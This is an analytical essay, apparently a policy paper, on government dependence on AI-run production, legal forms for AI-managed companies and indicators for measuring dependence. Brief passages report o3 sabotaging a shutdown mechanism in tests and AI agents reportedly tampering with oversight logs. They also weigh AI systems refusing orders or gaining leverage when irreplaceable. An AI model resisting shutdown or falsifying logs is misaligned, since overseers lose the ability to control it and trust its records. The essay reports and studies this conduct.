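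Irwin and colleagues answer five objections, but not the objection that a government that lived on a token tax would want people to buy more tokens. If a regulator proposed to suspend a dangerous model, the finance ministry would know how much revenue the suspension would cost. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that when a state redistributes AI tax revenue to people who no longer earn wages, it gains economic leverage over them, while they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers.

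Depending on AI for tax revenue is a more serious problem when AI provides a larger share of that revenue. Governments tax tobacco and still restrict smoking, but tobacco brings in only a small part of their revenue. Refusing to tax AI would not remove the problem, because a government would still want AI companies to invest and would have less money for people who had lost their jobs.

A government could reduce its leverage over citizens by giving them shares in AI companies and taxing the dividends. Citizens would then pay taxes again, and the Indonesian experiment suggests that people watch officials more closely when they think of public money as their taxes. Courts also tend to protect property better than welfare payments, but that protection would depend on a state that no longer needed the owners' work.

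## Whether the dependence survives when production has no investing owner

Citizens who held shares in AI companies would receive profits from production they did not direct. If AI systems also decided what to build and where, these companies would have no investing owner, meaning a person or firm that both chooses how much to invest and receives the return. Lindblom and Block wrote about governments that depend on such owners. A government might therefore expect to escape this dependence if its economy consisted mainly of AI-run production, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most operating and investment decisions.

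### What the classical argument needs

Lindblom and Block's argument depends on four conditions. First, someone outside the state decides how much to invest. Second, they invest less when the expected return falls. Third, the government needs what the investment produces, including tax revenue. Fourth, officials foresee a fall in investment and adjust policy to avoid it.

None of these conditions requires the decision-maker to be a person or to keep the profit. The investor in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model wants to spend the profit eventually, but officials worry about losing the factory regardless of why it is cancelled.

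Suppose an AI system runs a steel company and builds any plant that it expects to earn at least 8 percent a year after tax. A plant at home earns 10 percent before tax. With a tax of 15 percent, it earns 8.5 percent, so the system builds it. If the government raises the tax to 30 percent, the plant earns only 7 percent, so the system builds elsewhere. A human investor with the same threshold would do the same. The government loses the plant whether the company's dividends go to pensioners, to a charity or to nobody.

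If the system were instead told to supply the home market with two million tonnes of steel a year, it would build the plant at either tax rate, as long as the company had the money. An instruction can therefore make the system respond to the tax rate as an investor would, and a different instruction can remove that response.

Competition would favour firms that instruct their AI systems to seek returns. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand investment decisions to AI because those that kept strict human oversight would fall behind. A firm whose AI system kept building unprofitable plants would also fall behind, and run out of money unless someone covered its losses.

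The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of AI-run production, each large enough for the government to need it.

| Production | Dependence | Leverage | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run firm with passive shareholders | Yes | Yes, if the firm can invest elsewhere | Much as today |
| AI-run firm that belongs to nobody | Yes | Yes, if it seeks returns and can invest elsewhere | Depends on its instructions |
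| AI production owned by the state | Yes | None for investors, some for managers | Pressure to pay for losses |
| AI system that can refuse for its own reasons | Yes | Yes, if it is hard to replace | On the orders it would refuse |
| AI system that never refuses but has no substitute | Very high | None | On policies it cannot carry out |

### Legal routes to a company run by AI

American law may already allow a company to operate without human owners. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed doing this with a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2016) argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that such an agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides. For example, the founder might write that the company will sell a building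 whenever a certain program issues an instruction to sell.

The founder then has to leave without dissolving the company. Bayern's solution uses two LLCs with identical agreements. The founder makes each company a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each then has a member, but no human owns either of them. An LLC can also lose its last human owner by accident, because in some states it can survive the death of all its partners, as legal scholars explain in Technical.ly.

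Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubts that an AI system could form an LLC there by itself, because the state's rules assume some human involvement. Bayern's method avoids this difficulty because a human founds the companies.

Bayern (2019) asked whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The difference hardly matters to a government that fears losing investment, because in practice nobody can change either company's instructions. Bayern also thought that if one jurisdiction allowed companies with no members, they could probably operate in others. Burri (2016) was less sure that other countries would tolerate them and expected legal challenges.

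A more recent proposal, the "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), is a company that AI systems run but identifiable people still own. The AI managers act through a digital key, and every contract or payment carries a certificate that investigators can trace to the company and its owners. The main purpose is to hold AI systems and their owners accountable for harm. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) had argued that companies run by algorithms would mostly help criminals and that the law should ban them.

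Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's managers to obey the law because they need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, and a fine would leave them with less. If that is right, a tax would influence them too. Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxes might distort AI systems' decisions less than people's, because an AI system may not choose between work and leisure. Taxes may therefore have less effect on how much the system works, but a system that compares after-tax returns in two countries will still tend to choose the one with the lower tax.

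The owner of an A-corp can take out all its assets as dividends and wind it up, so the owner keeps one important investment decision, which is whether to leave money in the company. The state can tax the company, confiscate its property or dissolve it.

Delaware, the legal home of 68 percent of the Fortune 500 companies in 2022, is considering a similar form called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). In Fortune (2026), Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who heads the legal AI business Norm AI, explain that a single member, either a person or another company, would fund the AIC and an AI agent would manage it. The member would have to pay the AIC's debts only if the member had underfunded the company or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.

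Officials would have more control over an AIC than over an ordinary company. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, a committee would decide which AICs could join a 30-month trial, and each AIC would need limits on its activities built into its software before it started. Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its status or ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. The draft bill, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), needs a three-fifths majority in both houses, and the legislature does not return until January 2027.

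In 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina announced a plan for a "non-human corporation" that would pay low taxes and need no human shareholders, according to Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*. But the bill requires a human administrator to oversee each "automated company", according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*.

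Argentina's government says it wants to attract investment, and Delaware has a similar motive. Fees and taxes from more than two million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. Fasken reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has named revenue from AICs as one reason for the plan. In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), state representative Frank Burns describes the protection from liability as a way to bring in more of this money.

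Delaware's dependence on company fees may therefore be shaping the rules for AICs before any exist. The plan's supporters also argue that AI businesses would otherwise operate offshore, where American regulators could not reach them. Lobbying may have played a part, since Norm AI helped develop the proposal. The federal government depends much less on where companies register. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, has demanded documents about the plan because he fears it would shield AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

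### Companies whose profits no owner spends

An AI-run firm with passive shareholders would differ little from many large companies today. Someone who saves through an index fund owns a small part of hundreds of firms and has no say in where they build. The government would still depend on the AI-run firm's investment, and the firm would still have leverage if it could invest elsewhere.

If an AI system made a firm's investment decisions, officials might be able to predict the firm's response to a tax more accurately. A finance ministry with a copy of the system could enter a proposed tax and see which plants the system would cancel. The firm would then find it much harder to bluff about cutting investment. But it would have reason to withhold the copy, or to supply one that exaggerated the damage from the tax.

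Some companies already have controllers who do not receive the profits. A charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of Bosch, the German engineering company, and a separate trust holds most of the votes. In September 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 job cuts, mostly in Germany, to reduce costs in its car parts business. Bosch has to stay solvent and pay for new products, which requires profits whoever receives them. Foundations may be more patient than other owners, since Steen Thomsen and other Danish researchers have found that foundation-owned firms borrow less and survive longer. Such a firm might keep investing through a bad year, but a lasting tax increase could still affect where it builds.

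Since 2001, Welsh Water, which supplies most of Wales, has had a parent company, Glas Cymru, with no shareholders, only members who receive no dividends. Welsh Water still borrows from bond investors to pay for pipes and treatment works, so it has to convince them that it can repay. An AI-run company without owners would also depend on lenders' confidence if it borrowed. If it grew only by reinvesting its own profits, it would not need that confidence, and its response to policy would depend mainly on its instructions.

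The tax on uninvested profits that Przeworski and Wallerstein considered harmless to investment would collect nothing from an ownerless company of this kind, because the company reinvests everything and has no owner to pay. To collect revenue, the government would have to tax profits before the company reinvested them. With a return of 10 percent a year, assets of 100 grow to 673 in 20 years without a tax, but to only 387 with a 30 percent tax on profits. No shareholder would lose a dividend, but the government would give up some later production and the revenue from it.

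### State ownership and Kornai's soft budget constraint

If the state owns AI production, no outside investor can withhold the money to expand it. The government still depends on the output, and it may choose to have its companies behave like private investors. Norway owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, which seeks commercial returns and has invested in the United States and Brazil as well as at home.

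State ownership also creates pressure to overinvest, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai described in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). Hungarian state firms that lost money could usually count on a subsidy, a tax break or an easy loan. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to turn down a project, so they kept asking for more investment. Lindblom's officials worried that firms would build too little, whereas Hungarian firms wanted to build more than the country had materials and workers for.

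Suppose a project costs 100 and has an even chance of paying back 150 or 20. On average it pays back 85, so a firm that bears its own losses will turn it down. If the state covers any loss, the firm gains 50 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so it goes ahead. The firm gains 25 on average and the state loses 40.

The state could refuse to pay, but once it has paid for a half-finished plant, finishing it may be cheaper than abandoning it. An AI manager told to increase output would have the same reason as a Hungarian manager to keep asking for money. A government that relied on a single state-owned AI system to collect its taxes could hardly let that system run out of funds. The government would no longer have to reassure investors, but it would have less money for everything else.

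Hungarian managers also knew more than the ministries about what their plants could produce, which helped them bargain for easier targets. AI could reduce this advantage by making records more complete, or increase it if officials had to rely on the system's account of its work. Fasken raises a similar problem with Delaware's plan, under which AI agents would keep the logs that officials use to check them. Some AI agents have reportedly tampered with such logs.

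### Refusals and systems with no substitute

An AI system might decline certain work for reasons unrelated to returns. If it refused to help with mass surveillance, a tax cut would not change its response. The refusal would limit the orders the government could give, but it might not affect taxes or wages. Citizens might welcome this limit, especially if the state no longer depended on human police.

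An AI system's leverage over a government would depend on how quickly the government could replace it. Unlike strikers, copies of one model could all refuse the same request without organizing or losing pay, but a government with a different model ready could use that one instead. Many refusals today come from training that the developer chose, so the leverage belongs to the developer as long as it can retrain the model. It would belong to the system only if nobody could change the system's behaviour in time.

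Some evidence suggests that models can resist instructions. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The tests were artificial, and resisting a shutdown is different from opposing a policy. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that owners might reward AI managers by letting them use some of a company's assets for their own goals. A government could try the same with a system that refused an order, but this would fail if no reward could outweigh the system's reason for refusing.

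An AI system that never refuses has no leverage, but it can still limit policy if nothing can replace it. Old government computers have limited policy in this way. In March 2020, Congress wanted to supplement unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many state unemployment offices had outdated computers that could not easily calculate a supplement based on each person's wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week. Most recipients then got more than they had earned in their jobs. An amendment to cap benefits at former wages failed in the Senate on a 48–48 vote. Some senators preferred the larger payments anyway, so the computers explain only part of the outcome.

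No concession to business would have made those computers do the calculation. The states could only pay programmers or buy new systems, and both take time. A government would be in a worse position if it depended on an AI system that had no substitute, and the developer had closed and nobody else knew how to modify it. Officials would have to avoid any policy that the system could not carry out or that required switching it off.

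Public utilities also supply something that customers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. English water companies have a legal duty to supply households, which cannot choose another company. But most of these companies have shareholders, who can withhold new money while the water keeps running. In March 2024 Thames Water's shareholders refused to invest £500 million because they considered the regulator's terms too harsh. The regulator later let Thames Water raise bills by 35 percent over five years, before inflation, less than the 53 percent it had requested. The shareholders' refusal may have influenced that decision, but the company would have needed money for its old pipes anyway.

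The British government can also put a failing water company into special administration, which keeps the service running while officials look for a new owner. This works because a new owner can keep the same engineers. Special administration would not help with an AI system that nobody knew how to repair.

### Whether a missing owner helps the government

A government that cannot order an ordinary firm to invest might have more control over a company run by AI, because it could change the company's instructions by law. Delaware's draft already requires limits in an AIC's software, and a legislature could set the return an investment system must accept. In the steel example, the system's threshold was 8 percent, so it rejected a plant that would have earned 7 percent after tax. If the law lowered the threshold to 6 percent, the system would build the plant.

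Voters would then get factories that cover their costs but earn too little to attract private investors. Shareholders in an ordinary company would object because accepting lower returns would reduce their income, but if nobody owned the company, the only direct drawback would be slower growth.

The government could do this only if it could enforce the law against the company. An AI system with money and computers abroad might keep its old instructions and stop investing at home. LoPucki's worry that companies run by algorithms would move to the least regulated jurisdictions applies here. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can make registration a condition of access to their markets and computing power. This would work best for a government that controlled something the company needed. Officials could also set the threshold too low and then have to cover the losses, as Hungary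 did.

The counterargument is that an owner gives the government someone to bargain with. In 2008, for example, Hank Paulson could pressure the heads of American banks. According to Fasken, critics of Delaware's plan make the related point that companies behave partly because the people who run them fear losing their jobs, reputations or freedom, and that an AIC might have no such people.

Arbel and colleagues would answer that an AI-run company can sign contracts and lose its assets if it breaks them. This should work for a small trading company that the state can close without serious harm. It works less well for a company that manages hospital records, because every fine leaves less money for the service the government needs. The shareholders of RBS absorbed part of the loss when Britain rescued the bank, but an ownerless company has no shareholders to do so.

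Critics of the AIC have asked whether the law should require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. A guarantor would have its own money at risk, so officials would again have someone to bargain with. But it could also refuse to renew the guarantee if it disliked a new policy, so the government would still depend on an investor's confidence.

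## How dependence on AI could be measured

The Pentagon learned how long it would take to replace Claude only by doing it. A government could estimate in advance how long replacing an AI system would take and what it would lose in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far AI has disempowered people, but a single score would hide too much, because a government may depend heavily on a supplier that would lose too much by leaving, or give way to one it could easily replace. A government therefore needs separate measures of dependence, leverage and constraint.

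### Indexes published so far

Most existing indexes measure a country's ability to build or control AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released an index in April 2026 that tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The August update covers 184 projects, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. More than three-fifths disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

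These figures show where the projects get their parts, but not what would happen if a supplier withdrew. Chips that a country has already installed would keep working after a dispute with the manufacturer. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) also excludes contracts for ready-made commercial AI that do not add to a country's own capability, so a government that built no AI of its own and ran its benefits system on ChatGPT would not appear in it.

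Brause and Mulani, in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, come closer to measuring dependence. They compare 12 countries and blocs across six parts of the supply chain, from critical minerals to models, and assess control over AI separately from the ability to keep it running after a shock. They class the United States and China as fully sovereign, but CNAS argues that no country can be, because even the United States relies on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment.

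Adding scores can hide a country's most serious weakness. *Sovereign AI* (2025) defines a sovereignty index as a weighted sum over four pillars, including computing infrastructure and control over models. Suppose the weights are equal and a country scores 1 on three pillars and 0 on models. Its index is 0.75, but if its only model supplier withdrew, every service built on that supplier's models would still stop.

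*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) assesses a society's vulnerability separately from its capacity to cope and adapt, rather than combining them into a single total. Its suggested measures include national reliance on digital services. This would help measure dependence, but a researcher would need other evidence to tell whether a supplier could profitably withdraw or whether a government had changed its policy.

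### Separate indicators

The table proposes ten indicators and gives a known flaw for each.

| Quantity | Indicator | Data source | Known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Share of government revenue that comes from AI companies and their investors | Tax records | Other industries would replace part of it |
| Dependence | Share of public services, by value, that cannot run normally without AI | Register of AI uses | Agencies define AI differently |
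| Dependence | Replacement time: days until another system does the same work | Past changes of supplier, trial moves | Officials may underestimate it |
| Dependence | Tested fallback capacity: share of the service that staff can take over from AI | Drills | Staff can work at an emergency pace only briefly |
| Leverage | Supplier concentration | Contracts, usage records | Several sellers may offer the same model |
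| Leverage | The state's share of the supplier's income | Company accounts, contracts | It omits customers whom the state can influence |
| Constraint | Reversals: proposals that officials drop or weaken after a supplier's warning | Drafts, minutes of meetings | Private warnings may leave no record |
| Constraint | Exemptions from general rules for AI suppliers | Laws, permits, contracts | Some exemptions have good reasons |
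| Constraint | Rejected drafts | Ministry files | Officials may never have started a draft |
| Constraint | Official forecasts that a supplier would withdraw, with the decision that followed | Impact assessments | Officials can order a forecast to justify a decision |

Counting every use of AI would greatly overstate dependence. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which British financial firms rated only about 16 percent of the AI uses they had obtained from outside suppliers as highly material. A ministry where every department drafts emails with AI may depend on it less than one that uses AI only to pay pensions.

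A more useful register would start from the services. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes that firms list every AI component behind each important service, including AI inside products they have bought, and record how critical each component is and how easily they could replace it. A service is "degradable" if it could fall back on staff or simpler software within a tolerable time. An AI component is "irreducible" if the service fails without it. Governments could use the same categories, but officials would have to test each classification, since a manager may call a service degradable without knowing whether the staff still remember the old procedure.

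One published ratio looks like a measure of dependence but leaves out the most important quantity. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines a Dependency Ratio, which it tries out in a simulation, as

*D* = performance of the AI alone / performance of people and AI together

Suppose an AI system alone decides 80 percent of claims correctly, and staff working with it decide 90 percent correctly. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.89, which the paper classes as AI-dominated. The ratio would be the same whether the staff alone would get 85 percent right or 20 percent, but without the AI, accuracy would fall by 5 percentage points in the first case and 70 in the second.

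### Estimating the loss

An invented example shows how replacement time and fallback capacity combine. A benefits service pays out £40 million a day, and AI handles 80 percent of the work. If the AI stopped, staff could take over 10 percentage points of that, so 70 percent of the service, worth £28 million a day, would go unserved at first. Suppose the service then recovers steadily and is back to normal after 60 days. The average shortfall is half the initial one, so

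loss = ½ × *V* × (*a* − *b*) × *T* = ½ × £40 million × (0.80 − 0.10) × 60 = £840 million

where *V* is the value of the service per day, *a* is the share that AI handles, *b* is the share that staff can take over and *T* is the replacement time in days.

| Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|
| Steady recovery over 60 days | £840 million |
| Steady recovery over 30 days | £420 million |
| Staff can take over 45 points, recovery over 60 days | £420 million |
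| No recovery until a new system starts on day 60 | £1,680 million |

Halving the replacement time halves the loss. To save as much through fallback alone, the service would need staff who could cover 45 points instead of 10, so it would have to pay many people to stay in practice at work they rarely do. Keeping a second model ready would often be cheaper. The last row shows that the pattern of recovery matters as much as its length, because a service that moves its simplest claims first loses less than one that waits to move everything at once.

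The £840 million is the value of payments that do not go out on time. The state still owes the money, and claimants may eventually get it, but someone who cannot pay the rent may lose their home before then. The backlog equals 21 days of normal payments. If the restored service had 10 percent spare capacity, it would need another 210 days to clear the backlog.

This estimate measures only dependence. The loss would be the same whether the supplier went bankrupt, obeyed an export ban or left in protest at a new tax. It would also be the same whether the government cancelled a planned audit to please the supplier or carried it out anyway. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the size of a possible loss whether dependence constrains the government's decisions.

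### Switch-off drills

The values of *b* and *T* are guesses until somebody switches the AI off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that an organization may keep the legal right to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so without a workable alternative. Tested procedures for switching to an alternative make this easier.

A benefits agency could start by choosing ten of its hundred branches at random and cutting off the model there for one morning, without warning the staff. It would then compare them with the other ninety. If a branch that normally handles 1,000 claims a day works at a rate of 300 a day, the assumption that 70 percent would go unserved is right. If it manages only 220, then 78 percent would go unserved, staff can take over only 2 percent of claims from the model, and the estimated loss rises to £936 million. Urgent claims would need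 a separate route during the drill, and someone outside the branch should have the power to end it.

A morning without AI is too short to show how staff would cope for two months, because they can skip lunch or put difficult claims aside until they have it back. Skills may also fade from one year to the next. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did 17 percent worse once they lost it. Experienced officials may differ from students, but the result is still a good reason to run longer drills and repeat them every year.

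To measure replacement time, the agency would move one branch's real work to the reserve model and record how long it took to get security clearance, connect the model to existing software and reduce errors to their usual level. The Pentagon's experience showed that counting willing suppliers does not reveal these delays.

Accidental outages provide some evidence at no extra cost. The FSB mentions a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. A ministry could similarly compare its output on outage days and ordinary days. But most outages are short, and staff who expect the service back by the afternoon may simply wait.

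### Supplier concentration and income

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If three suppliers do 50, 30 and 20 percent of a government's AI work, *H* is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. It is 1 when a single supplier does everything, and 0.1 when ten suppliers have equal shares.

Measured concentration depends on which companies the researcher counts. Suppose a government buys equal amounts from five software companies, four of which use the same underlying model. Counting the software companies gives 0.20, but counting the model developers gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, customers on the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time, even if they used several clouds. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains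 that this happened because the legal duty fell on the developer. Governments should calculate concentration separately for software, models, clouds and chips.

Published data are rarely detailed enough to calculate a Herfindahl index. In the British survey, the three model providers that financial firms named most often accounted for 44 percent of the providers named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. The 2024 figure is compatible with a Herfindahl index from about 0.06 to 0.19, depending on how the shares are divided. It also reflects how often firms named a provider, which may differ from how much they used it.

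High concentration means that a government has few alternatives, but a supplier also has to be able to bear the cost of leaving. Culpepper and Reinke measured banks' power by the share of revenue they earned abroad, and the same approach works for AI suppliers:

state's share = supplier's income from that state / supplier's total income

By this measure the Pentagon had almost no hold over Anthropic, since their agreement was worth at most about 0.3 percent of the company's revenue at its early 2026 rate. But the ban on military contractors threatened much more of that revenue, so researchers should make a second estimate that includes customers the state could order or frighten into leaving. This estimate will be rougher because nobody knows in advance how many would leave.

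Researchers should also record how much of the work runs on computers the supplier controls, since that is the part the supplier can stop immediately.

### What carries over from the scoring of banks

Regulators score large banks using a method from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives five categories a weight of 20 percent each. The last column of the table lists what each category might measure for an AI supplier.

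| Category | Bank indicators and their weights | Possible measure for an AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Share of government work that its AI does |
| Interconnectedness | Assets in other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities outstanding (6.67% each) | Agencies and other suppliers that build on its models |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | Replacement time |
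| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | Number of systems designed around its models |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad, liabilities abroad (10% each) | Share of the service that other countries' laws could interrupt |

For each indicator, the Committee calculates

score = 10,000 × the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample

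and then combines the scores using the weights in the table. A bank with 3 percent of the total on every indicator scores 300. The list of systemically important banks starts at 130, and banks move into a higher group for every further 100 points. A bank with 300 points would be in the second group and need extra capital of 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can override the score, but only in exceptional cases.

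The 2026 list of global systemically important banks, published on 25 November, still used the five categories and 13 indicators, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). It named 29 banks. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that JPMorgan faced the highest extra capital requirement, 2.5 percent.

The Committee scores the damage a bank's failure would cause and ignores how likely it is to fail. The same method would suit measuring dependence on AI suppliers, because a government can estimate the damage from losing a supplier without guessing whether the company will go bankrupt or start a dispute. The Committee also publishes each bank's indicators and the totals, so outsiders can check the scores.

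Its use of market shares would work badly for measuring dependence. If every agency doubled the work it gave to AI and kept the same suppliers, each supplier's share and score would stay the same, although the government would lose far more if the AI stopped. The scores can rank suppliers, but a government also needs to estimate the loss in money or services.

Averaging can understate dependence on a small supplier that nobody can replace. In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was affecting some banks' scores more than it had intended, and decided to cap that category at 500 points. Suppose an AI company scores 200 in four categories but 4,000 in substitutability because it supplies the only software that can read old pension records. Its average is 960 without the cap and 260 with it. The uncapped score better reflects the risk to a government that pays pensions.

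Even a good score would not measure leverage, which RBS lacked in 2008 despite the damage its failure would have done.

### Counting reversals, exemptions and conflicts

Constraint is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires evidence that policy would otherwise have been different. Suppose the government drops 12 of 20 proposed rules that suppliers warned against, but also drops 9 of 20 similar rules that drew no warning. The warnings may then explain only about three of the 12 reversals. Even this comparison can mislead, since suppliers may save their warnings for rules that are already likely to be dropped.

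A department may excuse a supplier from an audit because it fears losing the service or because it thinks the audit is pointless. Researchers can compare the suppliers it excuses with those it audits. Fear is the more likely explanation if the department excuses only suppliers it could not replace quickly. Drafts and forecasts can also help to separate these motives, as in other research on policies that governments never adopted.

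A low number of conflicts is especially hard to interpret. A researcher who counted disputes between the Pentagon and Anthropic in the summer of 2025, before the Pentagon demanded an end to Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, would have found few or none. The Pentagon might have agreed with the limits, had no plans that conflicted with them, or disliked them and kept quiet because it needed Claude. An index that treated the absence of conflict as a sign of independence would give its best score to a government that was too dependent to object.

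### Gaming, secrecy and the lack of a comparison

People who know how an index works can change its figures without changing much of what it measures. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports the Committee's finding that banks shrink some positions, particularly in derivatives, around year-end, when regulators collect the data for the banks' scores. According to Finadium, the Committee has proposed using averages over the whole year instead. Similarly, an AI supplier could sell through several resellers to look less dominant, and an agency could rehearse for a drill or hold it on a quiet day. Yearly averages, random dates and outside examiners would make this harder.

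Many contracts are secret for commercial or military reasons, and public spending figures are a poor substitute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Such totals include research grants that no service depends on, and they understate dependence when a cheap contract supports an essential service. They may also miss AI inside other products, such as Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system. A national audit office could inspect the contracts in confidence and publish only the totals for each supplier.

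Regulators have made little progress with the most useful measurements. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that fewer than half of those responding collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. It found little evidence that authorities studied in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. Authorities mostly relied on firms' own judgements of which services were critical.

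It is also hard to find a government that does not depend on foreign AI but is otherwise similar to those that do. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that all 50 top-ranked foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products rely on, come from the United States or China. If Denmark and Norway both give a supplier the same exemption, comparing them cannot show whether dependence was the reason. Comparing agencies within one country is more promising, because some can replace their AI much faster than others.

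### Predictions made in advance

Researchers who look for constraint only after a decision can usually find an explanation that suits their theory. They can guard against this by publishing their predictions beforehand and stating which results would count against the theory. Culpepper and Reinke compare financial crises to the solar eclipse of 1919, which let astronomers test Einstein's prediction against Newton's. The expiry of a large AI contract could provide a similar test. For example, researchers could predict that once a replacement supplier is running, a government will revive an audit rule it had dropped. If the government does not, that would count against their theory.

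A government could create a better test by introducing reserve models gradually. Suppose 60 agencies use the same supplier, and the government can afford to give 30 of them a tested reserve model this year and the rest next year. It chooses the first 30 at random. Before the reserves arrive, researchers predict that these agencies will refuse more of the supplier's requests for exemptions than the other 30. Suppose that a year later each agency has received one request, and 18 of the 30 with reserves have refused it, compared with 12 of the 30 without.

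This result would only weakly support the prediction. If every agency had an even chance of refusing and the reserves had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15 percent of the time. For stronger evidence, the researchers would need more agencies or more requests. They would also learn only about decisions that agencies make themselves. A minister who fears losing the supplier's investment might block a national law even if every agency could replace its AI within a day.
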